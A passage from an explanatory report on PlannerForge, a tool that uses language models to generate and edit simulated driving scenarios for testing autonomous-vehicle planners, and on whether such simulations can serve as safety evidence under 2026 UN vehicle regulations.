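PlannerForge also tests whether edited scenarios are physically possible. An earlier tool, From Words to Collisions, has a language model write new vehicle coordinates directly, and only 31% of its edited scenarios were physically valid. PlannerForge sends nearly all of its edits through a traffic simulator, and at least 94% of the scenarios were valid for each type of edit. A collision is no use for judging the planner if the other car moved in a way no real car could. In valid scenarios, the earlier tool caused 16 new collisions and PlannerForge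 caused between 31 and 58, depending on the type of edit.

Some requests fail when the stages are run in sequence. With the better of two models, 165 of 200 requests (83%) resulted in a completed test. With a model that anyone can download, 156 did.

The developers then had a language model adjust the planner's settings, such as how strongly it avoids obstacles. Over 400 scenarios, the planner's success rate rose from 50.4% to 70.2% and its collision rate fell from 19.0% to 8.4%. The model probably didn't just tune the planner to those particular scenarios, because it chose identical settings in all 15 rounds, across five different sizes of test set. More likely, the original settings were poor. Either way, a developer can compare two versions of a planner on the same set of scenarios, even if some of the scenarios don't quite match the requests they were generated from.

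### When simulation counts as safety evidence

A developer who finds a failure in simulation can replay it, look for the cause and fix it. It is harder to use simulation to convince a regulator that a vehicle is safe, because the regulator has to trust the tests the vehicle passed.

The United Nations rules from June 2026 consist of a regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a global technical regulation, which each participating country has to bring into its own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country can decline to adopt the global technical regulation but must then give its reasons in writing.

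According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both rely more on how the manufacturer manages safety, on monitoring vehicles in use, and on a safety case than on driving tests with pass marks. A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe, and it can include simulation results. The manufacturer must first ensure that its virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026).

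For example, under an amendment to the global technical regulation proposed two weeks before the vote, manufacturers would have to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that together produce a simulated test) and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) is meant to provide more detailed advice and covers frameworks for judging whether a simulation is credible. The working group planned to refine that draft for its September 2026 session.

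Similar requirements already exist for other systems. The UN regulation on driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible for the car, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains (EUR-Lex). The European Union's rules for approving automated driving include criteria for assessing a manufacturer's results from such toolchains (EUR-Lex).

These requirements concern whether the simulation can be trusted to represent real driving. The tests in CARLA and LGSVL don't establish that, and were used to find failures rather than to argue that a vehicle is safe. A manufacturer using generated scenarios in a safety case would also need to show that each scenario contains the situation it is supposed to cover. If a language model writes the scenarios, it is arguably part of the toolchain, so its typical errors would be among the limitations to document.

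For Alice's scene, the record would have to include her description and photograph, the final specification, every default value, and the positions and speeds from the run. Suppose the safety case lists "follows a slower car in the middle lane" as a tested situation. If the tool put the orange car in the wrong lane, the safety case would contain a pass for a situation her driving system never faced.
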